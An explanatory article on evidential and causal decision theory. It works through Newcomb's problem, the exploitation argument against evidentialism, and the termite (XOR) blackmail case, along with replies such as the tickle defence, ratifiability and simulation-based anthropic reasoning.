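# Threats, Offers and the Case Against Evidential Decision Theory

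## Evidential and causal decision theory, and the argument from exploitation

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know what each option will lead to. The standard answer is that she should maximise expected utility. For each act, she lists the possible outcomes, gives each one a number (its utility) according to how much she wants it, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The act with the highest total is the rational choice.

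Philosophers disagree about which probabilities belong in that sum. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Roughly, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. Followers of EDT are called evidentialists, and followers of CDT are called causalists. Critics of EDT argue that anyone who knows how an evidentialist decides can get her to pay them, and that this is a reason to reject the theory.

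### The two formulas

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* starts with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she has more fun if she doesn't study, so she shouldn't study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. Suppose passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she hasn't, while failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she hasn't. Her chance of passing is 90 per cent if she studies and 20 per cent if she doesn't. The expected value of studying is then 0.1 and that of not studying is −0.6, so she should study.

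Evidentialists and causalists agree about the student, because studying affects the result of the exam. They part company when an act is a sign of something that it does not affect. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories in one notation so that the difference shows. Let A be an act, and let K stand for a way things might be in all the respects that A cannot influence. Let u(A, K) be how good it would be to do A if K held, averaged over whatever A might go on to cause. In a slightly compressed form, and summing over every possible K:

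EDT: expected utility of A = Σ Pr(K | A) × u(A, K)

CDT: expected utility of A = Σ Pr(K) × u(A, K)

Pr(K | A) is the probability of K given that the agent does A, and Pr(K) is the probability of K without that supposition. The two theories differ only in which of these probabilities they use. If doing A would give the agent no evidence about K, the probabilities are equal and the theories give the same advice.

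### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard case in which the two theories disagree in 1960, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor is an agent who forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast. In this case, the predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. He predicts correctly for 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers, and she knows this.

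| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow uses these figures to calculate the evidentialist's expected values, treating dollars as utility. If the evidentialist takes one box, the probability of the million is 0.9, so one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If she takes both, the probability of the million is 0.1, so two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. She takes one box because its expected value is higher.

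The causalist uses the same probability p that the million is in the box for both acts, since neither act can put it there or remove it. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

With these sums of money, an evidentialist takes one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent, so the conflict arises even when his accuracy is far below 90 per cent. The order of events does matter. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, insists that the chooser must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because thinking she does earlier might influence the prediction. Neal also observes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on the answer.

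The best reason for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with a thousand, and the chooser can decide which group to join. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT but sympathetically describe the thought behind it, which is that someone who wants to know what she would get from an act should consider only the worlds in which she performs it, and that Pr(K | A) is how likely K is in those worlds.

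The textbook chapter argues for two-boxing by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would leave the chooser better off. The friend would signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, since taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. The chooser knows this in advance, so she doesn't need the signal or even the friend. An evidentialist who takes one box therefore goes against advice that she knows to be correct given all the facts. The only comparable embarrassment I find for causalists is that they tend to end up with less money.

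### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers cite their winnings in defence of their choice. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), reports their taunt: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? He answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. There was no million to be had when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The textbook chapter draws an analogy with air travel. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket does not make them rich.

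Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, makes the reply more precise. He reads the taunt as an inference from the fact that one-boxers end up richer to the best explanation of it, which is that they choose rationally. He then imagines an observer who puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the chooser has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people take one box and green-eyed people take both. The blue-eyed people get rich, but they forgo $1,000 each time. Even an evidentialist would take both boxes here, because she knows her own eye colour and learns nothing about the box from her choice. Blue-eyed people are rich because of their opportunities. Wells thinks the same is true of one-boxers, who tend to have whatever feature of the brain the predictor looks for.

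He still allows that wealth can be evidence of rationality. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and people can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, those who take it for free gain $1,000 and those who pay lose $2,000. Everyone has the same opportunities, and the people who pay are poorer because they choose badly.

Evidentialists can answer the charge of unequal opportunity. In Gallow's paper, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the one-boxer holds that a comparison is fair when two people have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. By that standard the two faced the same choice, and the two-boxer predictably did worse. The two-boxer replies that in a fair comparison the million must be available to both equally often. These two standards of fairness correspond to the two formulas, since the one-boxer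 compares average winnings using Pr(K | A) and the two-boxer uses Pr(K). The taunt is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who has not already taken a side.

The same dialogue contains a case that is awkward for both speakers. Both boxes are transparent, and the million is present only if the predictor expected the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind. Fred sees the million, takes only that box and ends up richer than either speaker, because the box that could have held their million was empty. Both agree that Fred was wrong to leave the $1,000. The evidentialist's defence is that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice.

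Lewis also noticed that nobody can reward in advance a choice that EDT counts as irrational, except by surprise. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make that choice. Once an evidentialist believes him, the choice becomes excellent news, so EDT counts it as rational. In a single, fully described choice, she already picks the act with the best average result for people with her evidence. If she foreseeably loses, the loss must show up from another standpoint, such as the one she had before she saw some of her evidence, or one that covers several choices together.

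### Threats, offers and knowing someone's rule

Someone might profit from an evidentialist by threatening her or by making her an offer. In his essay "Coercion", Nozick distinguished threats from offers using a baseline, the normal and expected course of events. The university handout *Coercion: Nozick* (2026) explains that, on his account, a proposal is a threat if it would make the consequences of refusing worse than normal, and an offer if it would make the recipient better off than normal.

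The difficulty is deciding what is normal. A rescuer who will help a drowning man only on a condition is making a threat if people routinely save drowning men, but an offer if they routinely let them drown. Nozick also considers an owner who beats his slave every day and now promises not to beat him tomorrow if he does as he is told. This is an offer judged by what usually happens, but a threat judged by what morality requires. Nozick counts it as a threat because he goes by the course of events that the recipient prefers. Harry Frankfurt objected to the baseline itself. The next handout from the same course, *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), reports his view that a merchant who raises his prices is only making a poorer offer, even though he makes customers worse off than they have come to expect.

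For questions about exploitation, a simpler baseline is enough, namely how the recipient would have fared if the other party had made no proposal. A threat is a declared intention to make someone worse off than they would otherwise have been unless they comply. An offer is a proposed exchange that leaves the recipient no worse off than before if she declines it. Threats also differ from warnings. An employer threatens his workers if he would rather stay in business but commits himself to closing if they vote for a union. If he would close after such a vote anyway, and tells them so only to inform them, he is giving a warning. Whether he is threatening or warning them is disputed if he would close anyway but announces it to sway the vote.

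To know an evidentialist's decision rule, the other party must know enough about her beliefs and desires to calculate what she will do, as well as that she follows EDT, because EDT yields an act only when combined with probabilities and utilities. He may still predict well with less knowledge, for example from statistics about people of her age and education. He may also know enough to simulate her. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma*, treated simulation as the model of prediction, in which the predictor makes a replica of the chooser, puts it in a replica of her predicament and watches what it does. Neal argues that only simulation could make predictions nearly perfect, and adds that if the replica is conscious, the chooser cannot tell whether she is the replica. Then even a causalist has reason to take one box, because her choice may be what causes the prediction.

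In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) diagram Newcomb's problem so that the prediction and the chooser's act both depend on her decision rule, but the prediction does not depend on the act. The agents they have in mind include artificial ones whose source code other agents can inspect. On this picture, changing the rule before the inspection can change the prediction, but departing from the rule at the last moment cannot.

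### The argument

Lewis charged that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it, since other theories recommend one box for reasons that have nothing to do with news. They want a case in which EDT gives plainly bad advice that its rivals do not give. Cases of exploitation are supposed to supply one. A rule is exploitable if its followers foreseeably lose to someone who knows the rule, when another available way of choosing would avoid the loss. The argument then runs:

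1. Followers of EDT foreseeably lose to someone who knows their rule.
2. They lose because of how they choose, and not because the other party is hostile to evidentialists as such.
3. Losses of this kind count against a theory of rational choice.
4. So one should reject EDT.

Step 1 has to be checked by calculation in each case. In one candidate case, evidentialists who receive a blackmail letter pay, although paying does nothing to prevent the harm it mentions. Much depends on what they believe when they open the letter.

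Step 2 is needed because cruel predictors are too easy to invent. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone above a minimal level of rationality. Rational people do badly around him whichever theory of rationality is correct. A demon who fined every evidentialist, regardless of her choices, would show just as little about EDT. The critic therefore needs a case in which the other party responds to what the evidentialist does or would do. Even this may not be enough for a causalist, because Newcomb's predictor also responds to choices, and causalists deny that doing badly in Newcomb's problem counts against their theory. A causalist who uses the argument from exploitation has to explain why the evidentialist's losses are her own fault while his losses in Newcomb's problem are bad luck. Wells's condition of equal opportunity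 is one way to explain the difference.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Evidentialists cannot easily reject it outright, because Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have used a very similar step against CDT. As Weatherson restates their argument in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), everyone can see that one-boxing brings higher average returns, so CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. If foreseeable losses refute CDT, they should also refute EDT.

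Weatherson himself thinks that such arguments prove too much, and he uses a game to show this. A fair coin is tossed, and only the chooser sees the result. She announces "Up" or "Down", and then a predictor, who has forecast her plan for heads and for tails, guesses how the coin landed. On heads she should announce Up, which pays 40 if the predictor guesses right and 400 if he guesses wrong, because Down pays nothing. On tails an evidentialist compares the 44 she can expect from Down, if he has forecast Down, with an average of 34 from Up, if he has forecast Up, so she announces Down. Her announcements then reveal how the coin landed, so the predictor guesses right every time and she averages 42 a game. Someone who announces Up on both results leaves him guessing at random and averages 127. This second plan follows from a causal theory that Gallow has defended.

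EDT's apparent disadvantage disappears if the 400 is changed to 50. Each theory still recommends what it did before, but the evidentialist now comes out ahead, 42 to 39.5. The change affects only the payoff on heads, where the theories agree about what to do. Weatherson infers that comparisons of wealth show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, and that neither theory ranks acts on that basis. His example doesn't show that step 3 is false. But almost any theory loses to some rival in some cases, so anyone who relies on step 3 must explain why a particular loss reveals a bad choice rather than an unlucky set of payoffs.

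### Whether to reject the theory or to stop following it

Whether an evidentialist who expects to lose money should adopt another rule is a practical question, separate from whether EDT is true. A demon who tortures rational people gives everyone an excellent reason to become less rational, if they can do so in time, but no reason to think that irrational acts are rational. Derek Parfit pressed cases of this sort against David Gauthier, who held that the rationality of an act derives from the benefits of the disposition behind it. If Parfit is right, an evidentialist could take steps to stop following EDT while still believing it, and she could use EDT to decide whether to take those steps.

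The practical question also depends on facts that have no bearing on whether the theory is true. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) asks which theory a policy-maker should promote in a population that faces Newcomb's problem, assuming that people's beliefs about it are correct and that evidentialists would take one box. The answer depends on how much a switch from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. With the usual sums of money, EDT does better if the switch raises that probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point. CDT does better if the predictor looks only at traits that the switch doesn't change, such as age and schooling. So whether an evidentialist has reason to change her rule may depend on which predictor she is going to meet.

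One rule she might adopt is policy selection. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. Policy selection means choosing the policy that is best as judged before the observation, then following it afterward. With two transparent boxes and a reliable predictor, someone who follows this rule leaves the $1,000 behind, as Fred did, even though the million is in plain view. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if settling the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it, which leads to the same act.

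## The blackmail letter that evidentialists pay

Someone can predictably take money from an evidentialist by influencing what she learns before she chooses. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a message that does this.

They are interested in how a highly capable AI system should make decisions, so their victim is a program that plays the stock market. Rumours are going round about the chief executive of a company in which the program has invested. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4 per cent, and it expects to lose $150 million if there is one. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the program's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a message. He also finds out whether there is a scandal. He then sends the program a message in exactly two situations:

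- there is no scandal, and he predicts that the program will pay him $100 million on receiving the message;
- there is a scandal, and he predicts that the program will refuse.

The message explains this rule and asks for the $100 million, but it doesn't reveal which of the two situations is the actual one. Soares and Fallenstein call the case Evidential Blackmail.

The version that philosophers now discuss most has smaller sums and a human victim. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000 in damage. An honest and accurate predictor learns whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or if there are termites and she will not pay. Otherwise he sends nothing. The dilemma is called XOR Blackmail,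 after the abbreviation for "exclusive or", because if the letter arrives, either she has termites or she will pay, but not both. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same dilemma in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) to argue that evidentialists are "systematically exploitable".

### After the letter arrives

Suppose the homeowner has received the letter and believes it. She can then conclude that she has termites if and only if she refuses to pay. EDT evaluates each act using the probability of termites conditional on that act and the letter. If she pays, that probability is 0 and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it is 1 and she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. The trading program makes the same comparison between losses of $100 million and $150 million, and it also pays.

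A causalist uses one probability of termites, p, for both acts, because neither act can bring termites into the house or drive them out:

Expected loss from paying = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Expected loss from refusing = p × $1,000,000

Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever p is, even when p is 1. That case is uncomfortable for a causalist who knows that she will refuse, because she can infer from the letter that she has termites. She still refuses, since paying would raise her loss to $1,001,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that some readers will feel tempted to pay.

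Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. The causalist imagines changing her act while the letter and the termites stay as they are. A follower of FDT imagines her decision procedure giving a different answer, which would change what the predictor expected, and so perhaps whether he wrote to her, but not whether she has termites. She therefore considers possibilities in which no letter came, even though she is holding one, and concludes that being someone who pays would cost her money without protecting her from termites.

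This agreement between CDT and FDT is useful to critics of EDT. In Newcomb's problem, FDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing, so someone who thinks one-boxing is a mistake will object to both. Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case in which EDT gives bad advice and its rivals don't, and the termite letter is a good candidate.

The evidentialist's calculation relies on a correlation that the sender creates by choosing whom to write to. Among homeowners in general, people who would pay have termites as often as people who would refuse. But the sender writes only to payers with sound houses and refusers with termites, so among people who receive a letter, paying is perfectly correlated with having a sound house. Similarly, if a torch won't light because either the battery is flat or the bulb is broken, finding that the battery is charged shows that the bulb is broken, even though charging a battery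 doesn't break the bulb.

The sender earns nothing by writing to people who have termites and will refuse to pay, but his blackmail works only if the recipient believes that he does so. Suppose he wrote only to people who had sound houses and who he thought would pay. His letter would then prove that the recipient's house was sound, whatever she did next. If she refused, she would learn only that he had misjudged her, so an evidentialist would keep her $1,000. Under his actual rule, refusing would be evidence that she has termites, so she pays. The scheme therefore depends heavily on his reputation for honesty, even though he never has to send bad news to a reliable payer.

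A perfect predictor could also demand much more than $1,000. Once she has the letter, an evidentialist would rather lose any sum below $1,000,000 than discover that she has termites, however unlikely termites were to begin with. This can be a very bad bargain. If we treat dollars as utility, full insurance against a 0.4 per cent chance of losing $150 million would be worth $600,000 to the trading program, but it pays $100 million and is still not insured against the loss.

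### Before any letter

The situation looks different to someone who has heard the rumour but received no letter. In *Found Paper*, the gears to ascension (2023) opened a discussion of functional decision theory on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Heighn, went through the possibilities for people who would pay and people who would refuse.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
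| Would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Let t be the chance of termites before any letter. The expected losses are:

Payer: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

Refuser: t × $1,000,000

The payer's expected loss exceeds the refuser's by $1,000 times the chance that there are no termites. If the chance of termites is 1 per cent, she expects to lose $10,990 and the refuser expects to lose $10,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the difference as $1,000 because it counts the $1,000 payment even when she has termites. A predictor who never errs would not send her the letter in that case, so the correct difference is $990.

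In Evidential Blackmail, a program that would pay has a 99.6 per cent chance of losing $100 million to the researcher and a 0.4 per cent chance of losing $150 million to the scandal, so it expects to lose $100.2 million. A program that would refuse expects to lose only $0.6 million.

A letter does bring worse news to a refuser than to a payer. Imagine 10,000 homeowners who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse, with termites in one house in every hundred. The sender writes to the 9,900 payers whose houses are sound and collects $9.9 million. He also writes to the 100 refusers whose houses have termites. Each group has 100 infested houses, because a homeowner's willingness to pay has no effect on whether she has termites. It only affects whether she gets a letter when her house is sound or when it is infested. Someone who looked only at the people with letters would see payers losing $1,000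 each and refusers losing $1,000,000 each, and might well conclude, wrongly, that paying is better.

Refusers and payers can both find out the condition of their houses, but only payers lose any money. A payer who knows that the sender is at work can infer from an empty letterbox that she has termites, just as a refuser can infer it from a letter.

The sender also does not single out evidentialists. He would write the same letters to anyone who was going to pay, whatever her reason, and an evidentialist who somehow refused would lose nothing to him. Over the whole population, payers and refusers have the same chance of termites, so worse opportunities cannot explain the payers' losses, as Wells said they explained the two-boxers' poverty in Newcomb's problem. The chances differ among recipients, since every payer who gets a letter had a sound house from the start and every refuser who gets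 one already had termites.

An evidentialist may answer that she should compare herself with other recipients, because they share her evidence. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion, jacob_cannell, argues this way. He says that because the letter has already arrived in the problem as stated, only two of the four possibilities in the table remain, and the payer does better by $999,000. He grants that committing to refuse before any letter comes would be wise, and he thinks EDT would recommend it. He and Heighn therefore agree about nearly all the figures, but they disagree about whether to judge the homeowner's choice from the moment she opens the letter or from an earlier one.

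jacob_cannell also suggests that perfect prediction is rather like time travel, so that a decision made now can affect the past. This doesn't help him. As Heighn replies, what the homeowner's decision bears on is the prediction. Even if she could reach back and change it, she would change only whether the sender wrote to her, and the termites would be where they were. His point about evidence is harder to dismiss, and some evidentialists go further and deny that their theory recommends paying at all.

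### A predictor who makes mistakes

The termite letter also works with an imperfect predictor, which is more plausible. Suppose the sender correctly predicts 90 per cent of payers and 90 per cent of refusers, and that the homeowner put the chance of termites at 1 per cent before she heard from him. He can no longer guarantee what she will do, so his letter has to describe his prediction, not her choice. He writes if he found no termites and predicted that she would pay, or if he found termites and predicted that she would refuse.

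If she is a payer with termites, she gets a letter only when he misjudges her. For a payer, the probability of having termites and getting a letter is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the probability of having no termites and getting a letter is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. So if she gets a letter and pays, her chance of having termites is 0.001 ÷ 0.892, or about 0.11 per cent.

For a refuser, the corresponding probabilities are 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. If she has a letter and refuses, her chance of termites is 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or about 8.3 per cent. The evidentialist compares:

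Expected loss if she pays: $1,000 + (0.001 ÷ 0.892) × $1,000,000 ≈ $2,121

Expected loss if she refuses: (0.009 ÷ 0.108) × $1,000,000 ≈ $83,333

She prefers paying by a wide margin, even though eleven out of twelve refusers who receive this letter have sound houses. She would still pay if the sender asked for $82,000. For her to pay the original $1,000, he needs to be right only a little more than 51 per cent of the time.

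Judged before any letter arrives, paying is still the worse policy. A payer has an 89.2 per cent chance of receiving a letter, so she expects to pay $892 on top of the $10,000 that payers and refusers both expect to lose to termites.

Evidential Blackmail is more sensitive to the researcher's accuracy. If he were right 90 per cent of the time, a program that received his message and refused would face about a 3.5 per cent chance of a scandal, for an expected loss of about $5.2 million. That is far less than the $100 million he wants, so an evidentialist program would refuse. To get $100 million, he has to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time, because in Soares and Fallenstein's original figures the demand is so large compared with the possible loss and the scandal is so unlikely. With 90 per cent accuracy, he could still get around $5 million by demanding less.

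### Whether the letter is a threat

The sender of the termite letter does not threaten the homeowner, because he declares no intention of making her worse off if she refuses to pay. The house either had termites or didn't before he wrote, and if she refuses, he does nothing further. A homeowner who refuses is no worse off than if he had never written, and she learns early that her house needs treatment.

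The letter is closest to a request for money, made in circumstances that make paying good news. It isn't a warning of the kind an employer might give his workers, because refusing won't cause anything bad to happen. It is hardly an offer, because the sender proposes to give nothing in return for the $1,000.

Yudkowsky himself objects to the name "XOR Blackmail" because the case is not what people normally understand by blackmail. In his version, the sender adds that he did not put the termites there. Ordinary blackmailers threaten to reveal a secret, and the sender has none to reveal except the state of the house. One reply in defence of the name is that it describes the situation as the letter could lead a homeowner to see it. If she feels that she must pay up or have termites, she is mistakenly treating the sender as if he controlled them.

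People often say that one shouldn't respond to blackmail. The forum essay *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* asks whether "blackmail" there is a basic concept of decision theory or just a label for situations that people have learned to resent. It observes that humans have an idea of a default, of what it would be to do nothing, and count anything worse than the default as harm. The sender's default is not to write. Writing adds no termites, so he does no harm by that standard, and a maxim against giving in to blackmail would not cover his letter.

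A reputation for refusing therefore achieves less against the termite letter than against a threat to cause harm. Someone who threatens to cause the harm himself may leave a known refuser alone, and she then avoids both the payment and the harm. A homeowner known to refuse the termite letter avoids only the payment, because her chance of having termites is still 1 per cent.

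## Whether an evidentialist can refuse to pay for the letter

Some evidentialists deny that their theory recommends paying for the termite letter, most often by appealing to an argument that the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. Others accept that the theory recommends paying but reply either that paying is sensible once the letter has arrived or that the case is unfair.

### The tickle defence

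Eells was responding to a medical version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and a craving for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then get cancer more often than non-smokers. EDT seems to advise a woman who would enjoy smoking to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene, and nearly everyone finds this advice silly.

Eells answered that EDT does not advise against smoking. The gene can influence the agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what those are. Suppose 80 per cent of people with the craving have the gene, and those who smoke have it just as often as those who resist. Once she notices her craving, she should put her own chance of having the gene at 80 per cent whether or not she smokes. Smoking would give her no further evidence about the gene, so she may as well smoke and enjoy it.

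The argument's name, as Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains, comes from a story in which Newcomb's chooser feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Real choosers feel no such tickle, but Eells thought they had something just as good, which philosophers call a metatickle: a full description, T, of their own beliefs and desires. If K is again a way things might be that act A cannot influence, his claim is:

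Pr(K | A, T) = Pr(K | T)

Someone who knows T learns nothing more about K from her act, so EDT and CDT use the same probabilities and give the same advice.

Neal doubts that such a cause must work through beliefs and desires. He imagines a population in which everyone craves cigarettes, everyone knows the medical facts, and interviews find no difference in outlook between smokers and non-smokers. If smokers still get more cancer, the gene must influence which decision rule people follow, and nobody feels a tickle before deciding. Eells thought a rational person's training would overwhelm any such influence. Neal replies that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show how easily careful people can settle on a mistaken rule and keep to it.

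The termite letter raises a different difficulty, because nothing in the homeowner's character causes termites. The correlation comes from the sender's rule about when to write, which depends on his prediction of her act. If he never makes a mistake, then a letter followed by a refusal means termites, and a letter followed by a payment means a sound house, whatever her motives are:

Pr(termites | letter, she refuses, T) = 1

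Pr(termites | letter, she pays, T) = 0

Knowing T therefore doesn't help her. *Functional Decision Theory* concludes that an evidentialist pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge.

The defence works better if the sender predicts from her motives and is sometimes wrong. Suppose he relies entirely on a questionnaire about her beliefs and desires, and errs only when people act out of character. If she knows her answers and how he reads them, she can work out his prediction. If he predicted she would pay, the letter means her house is sound. If he predicted she would refuse, it means she has termites. Either way, her act adds no evidence about the house, so EDT recommends keeping the $1,000.

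Neal discusses a similar situation in a story about a game show. The predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. Before she chooses, she can infer that the opaque box is empty, so even an evidentialist in her position would take both.

However, the homeowner is safe from the sender only if she knows almost everything he relies on. She stands to lose $1,000,000 and he is asking for $1,000, so EDT recommends paying if refusing would raise her probability of termites by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A sender who notices something about her that she has missed could easily create a difference that large.

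Khan notes that Eells's tickle defence also leads an evidentialist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who likes EDT because its followers leave with the million therefore cannot use this defence to justify refusing to pay for the letter without giving up her reason for liking the theory.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, proposed a different repair. He thought an agent should judge her options by the beliefs she will have once she knows what she has decided. An act is ratifiable if, on the supposition that she has decided on it, no alternative looks better. Jeffrey proposed that she choose only ratifiable acts.

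Whether this helps the homeowner depends on what the sender predicts. Suppose first that he predicts her final decision, and that a last-minute slip would be no evidence about his prediction. If she has decided to pay, the letter means that her house is sound, and she would save $1,000 by refusing after all, so paying is not ratifiable. If she has decided to refuse, she has termites, and paying would only add $1,000 to her loss. Refusing is ratifiable, so she should refuse.

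Now suppose that he predicts what she will actually do, including any last-minute slip. If she has decided to pay but imagines refusing at the last moment, she must also imagine that he foresaw the refusal and that her house has termites, so sticking to her decision looks much better. If she has decided to refuse, a last-minute payment would be wonderful news, because it would mean that her house has no termites. Only paying is therefore ratifiable in this version. The original termite letter case works this way, which is why *Functional Decision Theory* can say that an evidentialist pays even when she already knows that she will.

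Jeffrey's requirement also runs into trouble in Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death has predicted where Tereza will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. In the version Khan studies, survival adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1.

| Where Death is waiting | If Tereza stays | If Tereza flees |
|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0 | 9 |
| Aleppo | 10 | −1 |

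Whether Tereza decides to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, she expects Death in the city she has chosen and wishes she were choosing the other. Neither act is ratifiable, so the requirement leaves her with no permissible choice. On ordinary EDT, she should stay, because Death will probably find her either way and staying saves the cost of the journey.

Later writers have tried to describe the process of deliberation more fully. In a model by Brian Skyrms, the agent leans gradually towards whichever act looks better, treats her own leaning as evidence, and recalculates. In Simon Huttegger's version of this model, evidentialists come to two-box. Khan shows that this approach does not reliably reconcile EDT with CDT in Death in Damascus, where the outcome depends on exactly how the agent's growing self-knowledge changes her probabilities. Reconciling the theories there takes further assumptions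 that Khan finds questionable.

Soares and Fallenstein think that attempts to repair EDT by letting the agent reconsider have largely failed. *Functional Decision Theory* adds an objection it credits to James Joyce. If evidentialists do well only after someone else has identified the best act and convinced them that they will choose it, then EDT is not what guides them to the right choice.

### If the homeowner might be a simulation

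A sender who predicts the homeowner's response to a letter by simulating her has to show the simulation a letter. The simulation must also be unable to tell that she is a simulation, or her response would be a poor guide. So a homeowner reading a letter cannot be sure that she is the real one. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that this kind of uncertainty changes what decision theories recommend in prediction problems and makes their reasoning "more updateless", meaning closer to that of someone who has not yet learned where in the scenario she is.

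Suppose the sender runs one perfect simulation for every house, and the chance of termites is again 1 per cent. The real homeowner will do whatever the simulation does. Suppose also that the simulation cares about the real homeowner's money.

| | House sound (99 per cent) | Termites (1 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Both would pay | Both read a letter; the real homeowner loses $1,000 | Only the simulation reads a letter; the real homeowner loses $1,000,000 |
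| Both would refuse | Only the simulation reads a letter; the real homeowner loses nothing | Both read a letter; the real homeowner loses $1,000,000 |

Somebody reads a letter in all four cells. Whether this should change the homeowner's estimate of the chance of termites depends on how people should reason when they don't know which of several people they are, which is disputed. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explains the two main positions with a version of Newcomb's problem in which a demon either simulates the chooser or tosses a coin, with equal probability. "Halfers" keep the probability of the coin toss at one half and divide the other half equally between being the simulation and being the real chooser, so they put the chance of being the simulation at one quarter. "Thirders" give the three possible positions equal weight, so they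 put it at one third.

A halfer who reads the termite letter keeps the chance of termites at 1 per cent, because somebody would be reading a letter whatever the state of the house and whatever she does. An evidentialist halfer therefore compares:

Expected loss if she pays: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Expected loss if she refuses: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

She refuses. These are the same figures she would have reached before any letter came. If she is going to refuse, she is 99.5 per cent likely to be the simulation, and if the house is sound, her refusal stops the sender from writing to the real homeowner.

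A thirder gives extra weight to situations in which two people read a letter. If she pays, this happens only when the house is sound, so her chance of termites falls to about 0.5 per cent. If she refuses, it happens only when the house has termites, so the chance rises to about 2 per cent. Her expected losses are about $6,020 from paying and $19,802 from refusing, so an evidentialist thirder pays. She would refuse only if the sender ran at least twenty simulations of each homeowner, because the one real reader would make little difference to the count.

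Evidentialists therefore need an independent reason to be halfers. They may say that the homeowner's act is already evidence about what both readers do, and that thirding counts the second reader twice. Causalists, by contrast, need an independent reason to be thirders. The 2024 paper reports a result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that, in suitable cases with simulations, CDT agrees with the best policy if the agent is a thirder.

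The reply also requires the simulation to care about somebody else's money. A simulation who cared only about herself would have nothing at stake, since she will never own a house. Even a halfer who cares only about herself should therefore count only the losses she would suffer if she were real. Her expected loss is $495 if she pays (a 99 per cent chance of a sound house, times a one-half chance of being real, times $1,000) and $5,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

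There is also no reason to expect every sender to simulate. A sender might study statistics about similar people, or prove from a program's source code what it will do without running it. One person's choice can also be good evidence about another's without any simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives the example of identical twins, arrested for robbing a bank, who reason so alike that each learns about the other from her own choice.

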